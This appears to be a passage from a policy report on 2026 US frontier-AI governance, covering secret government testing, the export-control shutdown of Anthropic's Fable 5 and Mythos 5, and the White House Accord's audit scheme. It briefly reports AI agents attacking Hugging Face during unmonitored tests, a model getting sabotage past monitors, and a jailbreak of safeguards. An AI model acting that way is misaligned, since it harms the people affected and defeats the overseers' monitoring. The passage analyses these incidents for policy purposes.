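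Officials could also look for a power outside section 3. Export controls are the obvious candidate after June, but they were designed to control what foreigners can get, and using them on a hosted model can cut off many harmless users. The government would then have to choose between persuasion and a measure that restricts far more than the problem requires. Anthropic has proposed a law that would let the government block a release in extreme cases, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*.

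Testing a model before release has some value even if the government can't block the release. The developer may not have known about the water plants, and officials who know can help the plants' operators prepare. The test also creates a record that the company was warned, though a secret record puts much less pressure on the company than a public finding would.

### Should the threshold be secret?

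A developer can't plan around a threshold it doesn't know. According to tportal, companies want to know early whether their future models will fall under the framework and what they must do before launch. Outsiders also can't judge whether the threshold is sensible. Nobody without clearance would notice if officials set it so high that almost no model qualified, or changed it for a favoured company.

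The case for secrecy is that a hacking test soon becomes unreliable once it is published, because its answers can end up in a model's training data, as OpenAI feared with ExploitBench. A list of the abilities that most worry the NSA might also show an enemy where American systems are weak. The government publishes crash-test results for cars, as the Associated Press notes, but nobody can use those results to make cars crash. Developers can also ask for a ruling on their own models, and officials say they will share the criteria with those who need them.

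That is a strong argument for keeping the test questions secret and a reasonable one for keeping the exact threshold secret. It is a weak argument for hiding the framework, which officials chose not to classify. The government could publish the procedure, the time limits and the names of participating companies without helping attackers. It could also report how often its testing led a developer to change a model or postpone a release.

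The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. On 1 September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act. Protect Democracy wants the framework, the names of the companies taking part and the legal authority for the scheme (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

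Allen also argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products, without legal authority. That goes further than the text of the order, which gives officials no veto, and the government needs very little legal authority to test a model that its owner has offered. But the objection would be serious if officials were in practice telling companies when they could launch. Only the framework and the companies' dealings with the government could show whether that is happening, and the secrecy makes it hard for the administration to answer him.

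### Could officials play favourites?

The joint choice of partners has also drawn criticism from Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, who told The Register that such measures could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. His concern is reasonable, because partners get weeks of access to a model that their competitors don't have. Officials could leave out a bank that had annoyed the president, or press a developer to include a friendly one. They could also delay ruling on the model of a developer they disliked, which would help its rivals.

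The administration's supporters could reply that somebody has to choose the partners, and that developers have biases too. A company that sells AI has reason to favour large customers, and might overlook the rural hospitals and community banks that Trump singled out in the order. Government officials may also know more than developers about which utilities a foreign army has been probing. Under the order, the developer and the government choose together, so a company can formally refuse a partner it doesn't trust.

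It is less certain that a company would refuse, given what the government did to Anthropic. The reported request that CAISI's staff answer informally to the White House adds to the concern. This makes it more important for the government to publish criteria for choosing partners, and perhaps to have a career official apply them rather than a political appointee, though none of it shows that anyone has chosen a partner for political reasons. The government could publish the criteria without revealing anything about a model's abilities.

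### Is a month long enough?

Thirty days is a short time to examine a system that can work for hours on its own. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. He gave the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only the booking may miss a huge mistake the agent made along the way. Someone therefore has to review every step, which is a lot of work when a hacking agent takes thousands of them.

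CAISI's small budget makes testing before release harder. The centre has about $820,000 for all its work over 30 days, less than OpenAI reportedly spent preparing patches for the Linux kernel. The NSA has far greater resources, so the shortage probably matters less for hacking tests than for biology and chemistry tests.

A longer window can also delay security repairs. If Heron can find dangerous flaws, its 50 partners can't use it to fix them until the government finishes testing, and criminals may already know about some of those flaws. Testing can also take place outside the 30 days. CAISI's agreements allow evaluations after release, and a developer can offer access earlier. In the Heron example, the testers could have another six weeks while the partners used the model, if the developer let them continue.

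A month is probably enough to find out whether a model can do something alarming, especially if the testers have their tools ready. It is much less likely to be enough to show that the model won't do something alarming on its own, because such behavior may appear only once in thousands of tasks. A fixed limit also allows the same time for a minor update as for a model with entirely new abilities. It would make more sense to keep 30 days as the normal limit and let testers ask for more when they find something they can't explain. They can already ask under the present scheme, but the developer can refuse.

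## The export-control order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Unlike the government's voluntary testing, an export-control order is binding on developers. On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed the order that set up voluntary testing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreigners from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone. The National Law Review describes the order as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

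### Nineteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, the version for partners, had fewer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company's own teams, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had already spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards.

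Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, found a jailbreak. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration about it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* recounts that an official told Axios the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

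At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg story, quotes from a copy. Lutnick required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get an individual licence before giving Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic disabled both models that night, but older ones such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

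Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the following Monday. On 23 June, Legion, a litigation-technology start-up that relied on Fable 5, sued the government over the order, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026).

Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again on 26 June. He now considered the safeguards good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, and he dropped the licence requirement for the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that this followed a review of national security concerns.

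Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. By then it had restored Mythos 5 only for a set of US organisations. It no longer needed a licence, but it kept coordinating with the government on access for its other partners.

### How an order about foreigners shut out Americans

Under export controls, a company needs a licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, because that person could take the knowledge abroad. Lawyers call this a deemed export. For example, if a chip company in Texas shows a controlled design to a French engineer in its office, it has exported the design to France.

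Lutnick applied the same idea to using an AI model. If a Canadian nurse in Boston asked Fable 5 a question, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let the model answer. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have stopped her, because hers is American. Anthropic would have had to know every user's citizenship, which it said it could not reliably check in real time.

Business customers made the problem harder. The National Law Review warns that a foreign employee or contractor may reach a model through a company's internal tools or an automated agent. Anthropic might see only an American company's account. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, which may have slowed the repair officials wanted.

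Reddie suggests in passing that the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Anthropic's practical explanation is convincing for Fable 5, given its many users, the immediate deadline and the threat of criminal penalties. The explanation is a little weaker for Mythos 5, which had few enough partners that Anthropic could have asked each one who was using the model. But Anthropic could hardly have done that in an evening, and most of the partners probably employ some foreigners.

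### Did Commerce have the authority?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security tell a particular exporter that a particular product now needs a licence. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the bureau has increasingly relied on such letters and sent some to Nvidia in 2025 about sales to China.

He cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Commerce's export regulations let it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will obtain an item.

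The hardest objection to answer is that the order conflicts with the bureau's own past position. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, by lawyers at Mayer Brown, cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the bureau said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the customer receives no source code or technology. Users of the model sent questions and received answers, while its weights stayed on servers. The article adds that Congress is considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the department lacks that power now.

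The lawyers also doubt that a model counts as "technology" under these laws, where the word means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Lutnick did not identify that item. A regulation about Chinese and Russian military intelligence is also an odd basis for cutting off users such as Canadian nurses, though the lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual reason to worry about foreign spies.

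The government also has a case. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the legal authority plausible but the facts murky. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, presents the government's argument that export controls have always covered software and intangible technology, and that a frontier model is exactly the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a former under secretary of commerce for export administration calls the policy problems in the case intractable.

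Legion asked the court to strike down the order, arguing in part that it went beyond what Congress had authorised. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never rule on that argument, and the department could claim the same authority over another company's model.

### What each side said about the jailbreak

On 12 June Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. After reviewing a report that it believed was behind the order, Anthropic said the jailbreak had turned up a few minor flaws that were already publicly known and that other companies' models could also find. It called the order a misunderstanding.

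Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published after more than two weeks of discussions with the government and Amazon, reports a more serious case, in which Fable 5 also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. But every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, barring foreigners from Fable 5 did nothing to keep this ability from China.

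Anthropic says it had deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that they would be more likely to catch dangerous ones. According to the company, the jailbreak got some of these borderline requests through but did not unlock the model's advanced hacking skills. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which it says stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts ordinary programming work more often.

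Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That would be important support, but the public has only Anthropic's account of it.

The government has explained itself much less. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The official said Anthropic had been unwilling to address the government's concerns and that this had damaged trust.

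In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, took questions from a House committee. As S&P Global (2026) reports, he would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised the alarm, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the department.

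Both sides could be partly right. The jailbreak may have been minor, and Anthropic may still have dismissed officials' concerns when they first called. A company that learns of a possible jailbreak in its strongest public model three days after launch should investigate immediately and be ready to pause. But it doesn't have to pause every time an official asks, especially if it can show that the jailbreak gives users nothing beyond what older models can do.

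Anthropic has the better evidence on the severity of the jailbreak, because it named the models it tested and anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. Kessler offered no test with a different result. His answer also leaves CAISI's position unclear, since its researchers reportedly admired the safeguards that the government had found too risky. CAISI might have thought the safeguards were strong but the model was still too dangerous to spread. Outsiders can't tell without a published assessment.

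### "Analyze and approve"

When the controls ended, Lutnick said his department had worked closely with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. An official might describe granting a licence in the same way, yet four weeks earlier Trump had signed an order with a clause against mandatory licensing and preclearance for new models. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* accuses the administration of bypassing its own order to use the fastest and least accountable power it had.

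The clause limits only its own section of the order, and agencies keep their other legal powers, so Trump had not ruled out a licence requirement under export law.

For Anthropic, however, the practical difference was small. For two weeks it needed permission to offer either model to any foreigner, and Fable 5 remained unavailable until Lutnick was satisfied. Commerce set no general rule, and a developer that receives no letter can still launch, though it can't find out in advance whether one is coming. Transformer therefore went too far when it concluded that developers now need the government's permission to release a frontier model.

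### Can a company still say no?

Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reports that in exchange for the government lifting the controls, Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about any malicious activity it found, and to help write standards for later models. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff to help them and computing power for joint research.

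The company might have promised much of this anyway. It had worked with federal testers for nearly two years and had said publicly that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. But it negotiated while its best public model was switched off, so it is hard to know which promises it would have made freely.

Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, connected the two measures at the July hearing. Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Trump's June order contains no penalty for declining, but Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the order.

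How strongly this threat affects a company depends on more than the length of Anthropic's shutdown. If a developer saw a one-in-ten chance of a 19-day shutdown for refusing the government's 30 days of testing, it would expect to lose about two days by refusing, far fewer than it might lose by waiting for the testers. But Lutnick's letter had no end date, and a company can plan for a late launch much more easily than for the sudden loss of a product its customers already depend on. Anthropic had also filed confidentially for a stock-market listing a few weeks earlier, so investors would be especially sensitive to such a loss.

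Anthropic's experience is a problem for Kessler's argument, because the company had cooperated. The government reviewed Fable 5 before launch, but the review did not protect the company. The testers had no power to approve or forbid anything, so CEPA, a policy institute, overstates their role when it says the government had "reviewed and cleared" the model. Anthropic reportedly refused an informal request to pause, and other developers could reasonably conclude that they should do whatever officials ask, whether or not it is in the voluntary scheme. The Cato Institute expects them to be "looking over their shoulder" for creative uses of enforcement powers.

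Within two weeks, on 26 June, one developer announced that it had shown its next models to the government and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Mondaq does not name the company, but the date and description fit OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6 Sol in June and July, so that release very probably followed a government request.

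Fear of an export-control letter may not have caused the delay, since OpenAI had restricted powerful hacking models before and might have chosen a gradual release anyway. But its announcement called the restriction a "short-term step" and the best way to reach wider availability within weeks, which reads more like accepting a condition than like a company's own safety decision. Officials wouldn't have needed to threaten anyone, because every developer had just seen Anthropic lose its newest models in an evening.

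### Was the speed worth it?

The best argument for the order is its speed. Lutnick acted three days after the launch, and Anthropic complied within hours, whereas a new law or a lawsuit would have taken months. Officials couldn't be sure on 12 June that the jailbreak was as narrow as Anthropic believed. If it had given anyone with an account the model's full hacking ability, waiting even a few days could have been disastrous. A false alarm would leave customers using older models for a while. That difference in potential harm can justify a brief halt on fairly weak evidence.

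That argument supports a three-day closure much better than an eighteen-day one. A competent team could have checked within days whether older models reproduced Amazon's findings, and Anthropic said on the first evening that those models did. They stayed online throughout, so any danger in the findings remained while Fable 5 was closed. If the findings weren't dangerous, there was little reason to keep it closed, unless officials feared that the jailbreak could unlock something worse. That would have been a fair concern, but they never explained it publicly.

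Export control was also badly matched to the danger. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak while a British hospital's security team lost access to the model. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a cybersecurity researcher who considered the shutdown "an own goal" for national defence.

The procedure gave outsiders little chance to catch a mistake. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government still had not published its order days after the shutdown. The government held no hearing. Kessler confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review, because an "is informed" letter, unlike a licence decision, doesn't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*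 (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's main complaint that the government has enormous power over frontier models but no coherent framework for when to use it.

Officials could have acted quickly and still used a standard. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would score low on the first two. A scale written by the companies it applies to needs outside scrutiny, but with even a rough version, Commerce would have had to state what it feared. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that Commerce instead identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control that every developer can read.

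A published control would also make it easier to tell whether officials treat companies alike. No similar order against OpenAI became public after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The cases differ, since OpenAI's agents did their damage during tests and the company stopped the tests itself. Because these letters are private, outsiders can't be certain that Anthropic was the only developer to get one.

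Anthropic had particular reason to worry about fair treatment. On 27 February and 3 March, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to permanently stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing business with it. Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation on 27 August and ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She called the government's record justifying its actions "slim" in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reported that she found the Pentagon had punished the company for its criticism, and that the government was expected to fight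 the ruling.

Her ruling was about different officials using a different power, so it doesn't show that Lutnick acted out of spite. He had a report from outside the government, and he lifted the controls in less than three weeks, which someone trying to ruin the company would be unlikely to do. But the administration was already in court over one national-security measure against Anthropic when it imposed another without giving reasons. A short written explanation on 12 June, even with the technical details removed, would have made it much easier to believe that the jailbreak was the real reason.

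## Voluntary commitments and the White House Accord

Most of what the federal government has obtained from frontier developers since 2023 rests on voluntary commitments rather than statute. The most recent are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, by contrast, could shut down two of Anthropic's models with a letter because he claimed statutory authority and could threaten penalties.

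### Who can hold a company to a promise

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law required and that carries no penalty of its own. For example, a developer might say in its safety framework that it will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. If it stops testing, customers, staff and journalists can complain, but none of them bargained for the promise, and the company can usually end it by publishing a new policy.

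If the company makes the same promise to the president, officials may remember it when they next buy software or consider an export restriction. They still can't ask a court to order the test, because American courts generally enforce a promise only if somebody gave something in return for it.

A contract supplies that exchange. If a hospital group pays for the model on condition that the developer runs the test, the group can sue or cancel the contract if the developer doesn't. People who live near the hospital usually can't, though an attack with a biological weapon would hurt them just as much.

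The promises Anthropic made in June to get the export controls lifted are hard to classify. Whatever their legal form, they look more like part of a bargain than voluntary commitments.

### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. They agreed to test new models before release, partly with independent experts, for dangers such as help with weapons and cyberattacks, and to publish a report on the abilities and limits of each significant new model. The commitments covered only models more powerful overall than the best models then available, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation on the same subjects took effect.

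None of the seven companies promised to hold a model back because of a bad test result. A developer could have found that its model helped with nerve agents, reported this, and launched anyway. This would have gone against the spirit of the commitments, which officials presented as a way to make products safe before release, but it would not have broken any specific promise.

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories included xAI, Samsung, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, now known as Z.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and describe how the company would keep its models below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't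 keep the model below those thresholds.

This is the most demanding promise about release that the large developers have made together. But each company set its own thresholds, so it could comply with the wording by choosing one that no model was likely to reach.

### What the six companies signed

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Accord after a meeting at the White House. Infosecurity Magazine lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Nvidia mainly sells chips, and the Accord covers only the models that the company trains itself. Microsoft and Amazon, which made commitments in 2023, did not sign.

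The text is 308 words long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of "controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They should cover areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and keep models from hacking or accessing technical systems in unintended ways.
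2. An internal team with the power to make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

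The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and they acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

*Incumbent Advantage*, a critical newsletter article from AI Central, objects that the Accord uses "should" throughout. The objection has some force, since "every company should hire an auditor" recommends something without committing anyone to it. But the six signatories end by calling the four layers critical whether or not anyone requires them, and add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which makes the recommendations a promise.

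The Accord is stronger than its predecessors in some ways and weaker in others.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies at signing | 7 | 16 | 6 |
| Checks before release | Tests by staff and independent experts | Risk assessment against thresholds set in advance | Monitoring of capabilities and alignment, starting in training |
| If the danger is too great | No rule | Do not develop or deploy the model | Fix the problem, with no rule about release |
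| Outsiders' role | Experts help test models | Companies explain what role outsiders have, if any | An auditor or evaluator assesses the controls |
| Publication | A report on each significant new model | A safety framework and news of how the company applies it | None required |

The new promises are useful. They cover training as well as deployment, which made sense after a summer in which models had attacked real systems during tests. They also call for an outside auditor and a board committee, which neither earlier text did. But the signatories made no new promise to stop training or deploying models. A company could learn from its auditor that its monitoring was broken, launch a new model the next day, and still comply with the Accord by repairing the monitoring some months later.

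The Accord also doesn't name the risk from AI systems that speed up AI research, though OpenAI and Anthropic both have thresholds for it. Amodei has proposed that a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

### The deadlines set in December

The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the president's AI task force met representatives of the signatories. SpaceX attended for xAI, which it owns. CNA quotes the White House's statement on what they agreed:

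- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire its external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It "will aim" to have its board committee meet by the same date to review its compliance with the Accord.

According to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), Semafor's reporters thought the meeting "adds heft" to an accord they called nonbinding. They have a point, because a journalist can ask each company on 1 January who its auditor is, a more specific question than anyone could have asked about "robust internal processes".

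The order of the steps is a little strange, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor will use. The auditor could help write them, but would then be judging its own advice. Four weeks is also very little time to choose an auditor for systems this new, so companies will probably turn to organisations they already work with. The published goals set no deadline for finishing the first audit or for fixing what the auditor finds.

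### What "morally binding" can mean

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had seen among developers. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce the Accord.

A voluntary commitment can create a duty even if no court would enforce it. If you promise to collect a friend's child from school, you have a duty to do it because your friend has stopped making other arrangements. The signatories invited similar reliance. They wrote that companies should develop their technology in a way that builds trust with customers and the public, and Zuckerberg posted that the Accord "should give people more confidence" in each lab's technology. A person who gives an AI agent access to their email partly because of such assurances has a fair complaint if the company never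 meant to honor them.

Whoever receives a promise can release the person who made it. Trump or a later president could therefore release the companies from theirs if they made it only to him, but not if they also made it to the public, as the text suggests.

However, a moral duty to keep a vague promise is itself vague. Two honest directors could disagree about whether a company's controls are "robust" and still both believe the company had kept its word. Blame would also hurt some companies more than others. Anthropic presents itself as careful and would suffer badly if people thought it had lied about an audit, while a company without that reputation would have less to lose.

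Officials can also pressure companies directly, as they did with the export controls in June. That pressure may well make companies meet the deadlines, but it relies on their fear of what officials might do, and that fear would be equally effective in making them comply with a bad demand.

### When a broken promise becomes deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can give a voluntary promise some legal force. For decades it has used the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, the agency has to show three things:

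1. The company made a statement, or left something out, in a way that was likely to mislead people.
2. The people it was likely to mislead were consumers behaving reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The matter was material, meaning it was likely to affect what consumers chose or did.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. It generally presumes that explicit claims are material, and it readily treats safety claims as material too.

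If a developer told its customers in February 2027 that an independent auditor checks its safety controls, but had never hired one, the FTC would have an easy case. If the developer had hired an auditor who spent two days reading policy documents and saw no logs, the claim would be literally true, and the FTC would have to show that a reasonable customer would have understood "checks" to mean something more thorough.

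A missed deadline is harder for the FTC to challenge as deceptive. If the board committee first meets in March, the company can answer that it only "aimed" to meet in January. The FTC would probably need evidence that the company had no real plan to meet the date, or that it kept advertising its board's oversight after deciding not to provide it. A company that openly leaves the Accord before it stops the audits has not deceived anyone.

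The Accord also may not count as a statement to consumers, since the companies signed it with the president. Zuckerberg's post helps the FTC argue that it does, because he presented the Accord to the public as a reason to trust the product. A sales page or system card that repeated the promise would be even stronger evidence.

Even if the FTC wins, a first violation usually brings an order rather than a fine. The order forbids the company to repeat the deception, often lasts 20 years, and can require regular outside assessments. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) correctly notes that FTC investigations can end in civil penalties, but in deception cases those penalties generally come only after a company breaks an existing order. In 2021, the Supreme Court also made it harder for the agency to win refunds for consumers.

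Facebook went through both stages. In 2011 the FTC accused the company of telling users they could keep information private and then letting others see it. Facebook settled by accepting an order and paid nothing. In 2019, eight years after the first accusation, it paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken the order.

The law on deception also gives companies a reason to promise less. The FTC can much more easily show that a developer broke a precise published rule for pausing a model than a промise to "take safety seriously." The agency's power over unfair practices partly solves this problem because it doesn't depend on a promise. The FTC would have to show that a practice caused or was likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they couldn't reasonably avoid, and that the benefits didn't outweigh the injury. A case in which an AI agent breaks into a website and exposes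 its users' data might meet that test.

### The FTC's inquiry into AI companies

Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with harmful uses of frontier models. Duball points out that Trump left out the FTC. The next day, an FTC official confirmed that the agency was already investigating the industry.

The FTC's inquiry covers Anthropic and OpenAI, and *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that it also covers METR. On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency wanted marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The marketing materials matter for a deception case because investigators can compare what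 a company told its customers with its own records.

On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The agency sent similar demands to people at other AI companies but did not name them. By early November it had taken no formal action against Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic warned investors that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change its models' design.

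The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is in an awkward position because he co-chairs the task force carrying out the Accord while his agency investigates two of the signatories. He will learn things in one role that help in the other, and he can tell the companies in person what he expects. But a company might reasonably wonder whether cooperating with the task force will earn it gentler treatment from the FTC, or whether what it tells the task force will end up in a complaint. According to AI Central, Ferguson has also described the labs' safety campaign as a strategy for shutting out competitors, so he may be sceptical of their promises for reasons largely unrelated to whether they kept them.

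Including METR could have a side effect on audits. Few organisations can examine a frontier developer's controls, and some may hesitate if the work could bring a federal demand for documents. But an auditor that expects investigators to read its files has good reason to be careful.

### What an audit of controls can show

An auditor of controls checks whether a control exists, whether its design would catch the problem it is meant to catch, and whether staff used it over a period of time. For example, to audit OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most severe alerts, an auditor could read the rule, check that the alerting software can identify those alerts, and time the responses to a sample of them from the logs.

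Even without knowing how the model works internally, an auditor who compared a list of OpenAI's tests with a list of monitored systems should have noticed the unmonitored tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

Sampling has limits, however. If an auditor checks 60 alerts at random and finds that staff handled all of them properly, the true failure rate could still be close to 5%, because at that rate a sample of 60 would show no failures about one time in twenty (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046). That may be good enough for a routine control, but it is much less reassuring if a single failure could let an agent into a hospital's network.

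Rare misbehaviour is even harder to find. Suppose an agent does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 tasks and no monitor flags it. An auditor who carefully reads 300 random transcripts has about a 3% chance of seeing even one case. Reading only the alerts would not help, because these cases never trigger one.

The larger limitation is that a model can be unsafe even when its controls work as designed. An auditor might confirm that OpenAI's monitors covered every task GPT-6 Astra did, that every alert reached a person, and that staff responded on time. Astra could still have got sabotage past the monitors, as it sometimes did in OpenAI's own tests. Similarly, a classifier might block every request it was trained to recognise but miss a jailbreak that nobody thought of, or a company might correctly apply a threshold that it had set too high.

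Facebook again offers a precedent. Under its 2012 order, the accounting firm PwC regularly assessed the company's privacy controls and reported that they had worked effectively in the two years to February 2017. During those two years, Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained its users' data without permission. The full scale became public only in 2018, when Facebook estimated that the data covered up to 87 million people.

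The signatories could avoid some of this by asking their auditors to do more. The Accord lets a company hire an "auditor or evaluator", and an evaluator normally tests the model as well as reviewing the paperwork. The White House said in December that the external auditors would "monitor model safety", a much broader job than assessing whether controls operate "as intended". A company that gives its auditor only the narrower job should not tell customers that the auditor found its model safe.

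### Who pays the auditor, and who reads the report

The Accord has no rules on auditors' qualifications, independence or methods, as the National Law Review points out, and gives the government no role in choosing or approving them. It also sets up no common auditor or testing method for the six companies, according to Kumari's *US AI accord*. Each company will presumably choose and pay its own auditor.

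An auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to avoid upsetting its client. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million from providing it with other services. Enron collapsed the following year, after Andersen had approved accounts that hid large debts.

Companies have always paid their own financial auditors, and investors still find audited accounts far more useful than unaudited ones. But financial auditors work under laws that have no equivalent in the Accord. After Enron, Congress created a board to inspect them, restricted the consulting they can sell to audit clients, and required the lead partner on each audit to rotate. Investors can sometimes sue them too. An AI auditor faces few of these pressures, and refusing a fee removes only part of the problem, as METR's inquiry at OpenAI showed.

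The signatories could copy some of the protections without a law. They could pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors, or hire each auditor for a fixed term that the company can't cut short. The board committee, rather than the managers whose work will be examined, could choose the auditor.

The auditor's report goes to the board committee, and no one has to publish it. Companies have decent reasons for keeping parts of it private, since a list of weaknesses in a developer's monitoring would help an intruder. The auditor could still publish a one-page summary of its overall opinion, what it was allowed to examine, who paid for the audit, and how many serious problems were still open. Without such a summary, the public will have only the company's word that it passed, roughly as before the Accord.

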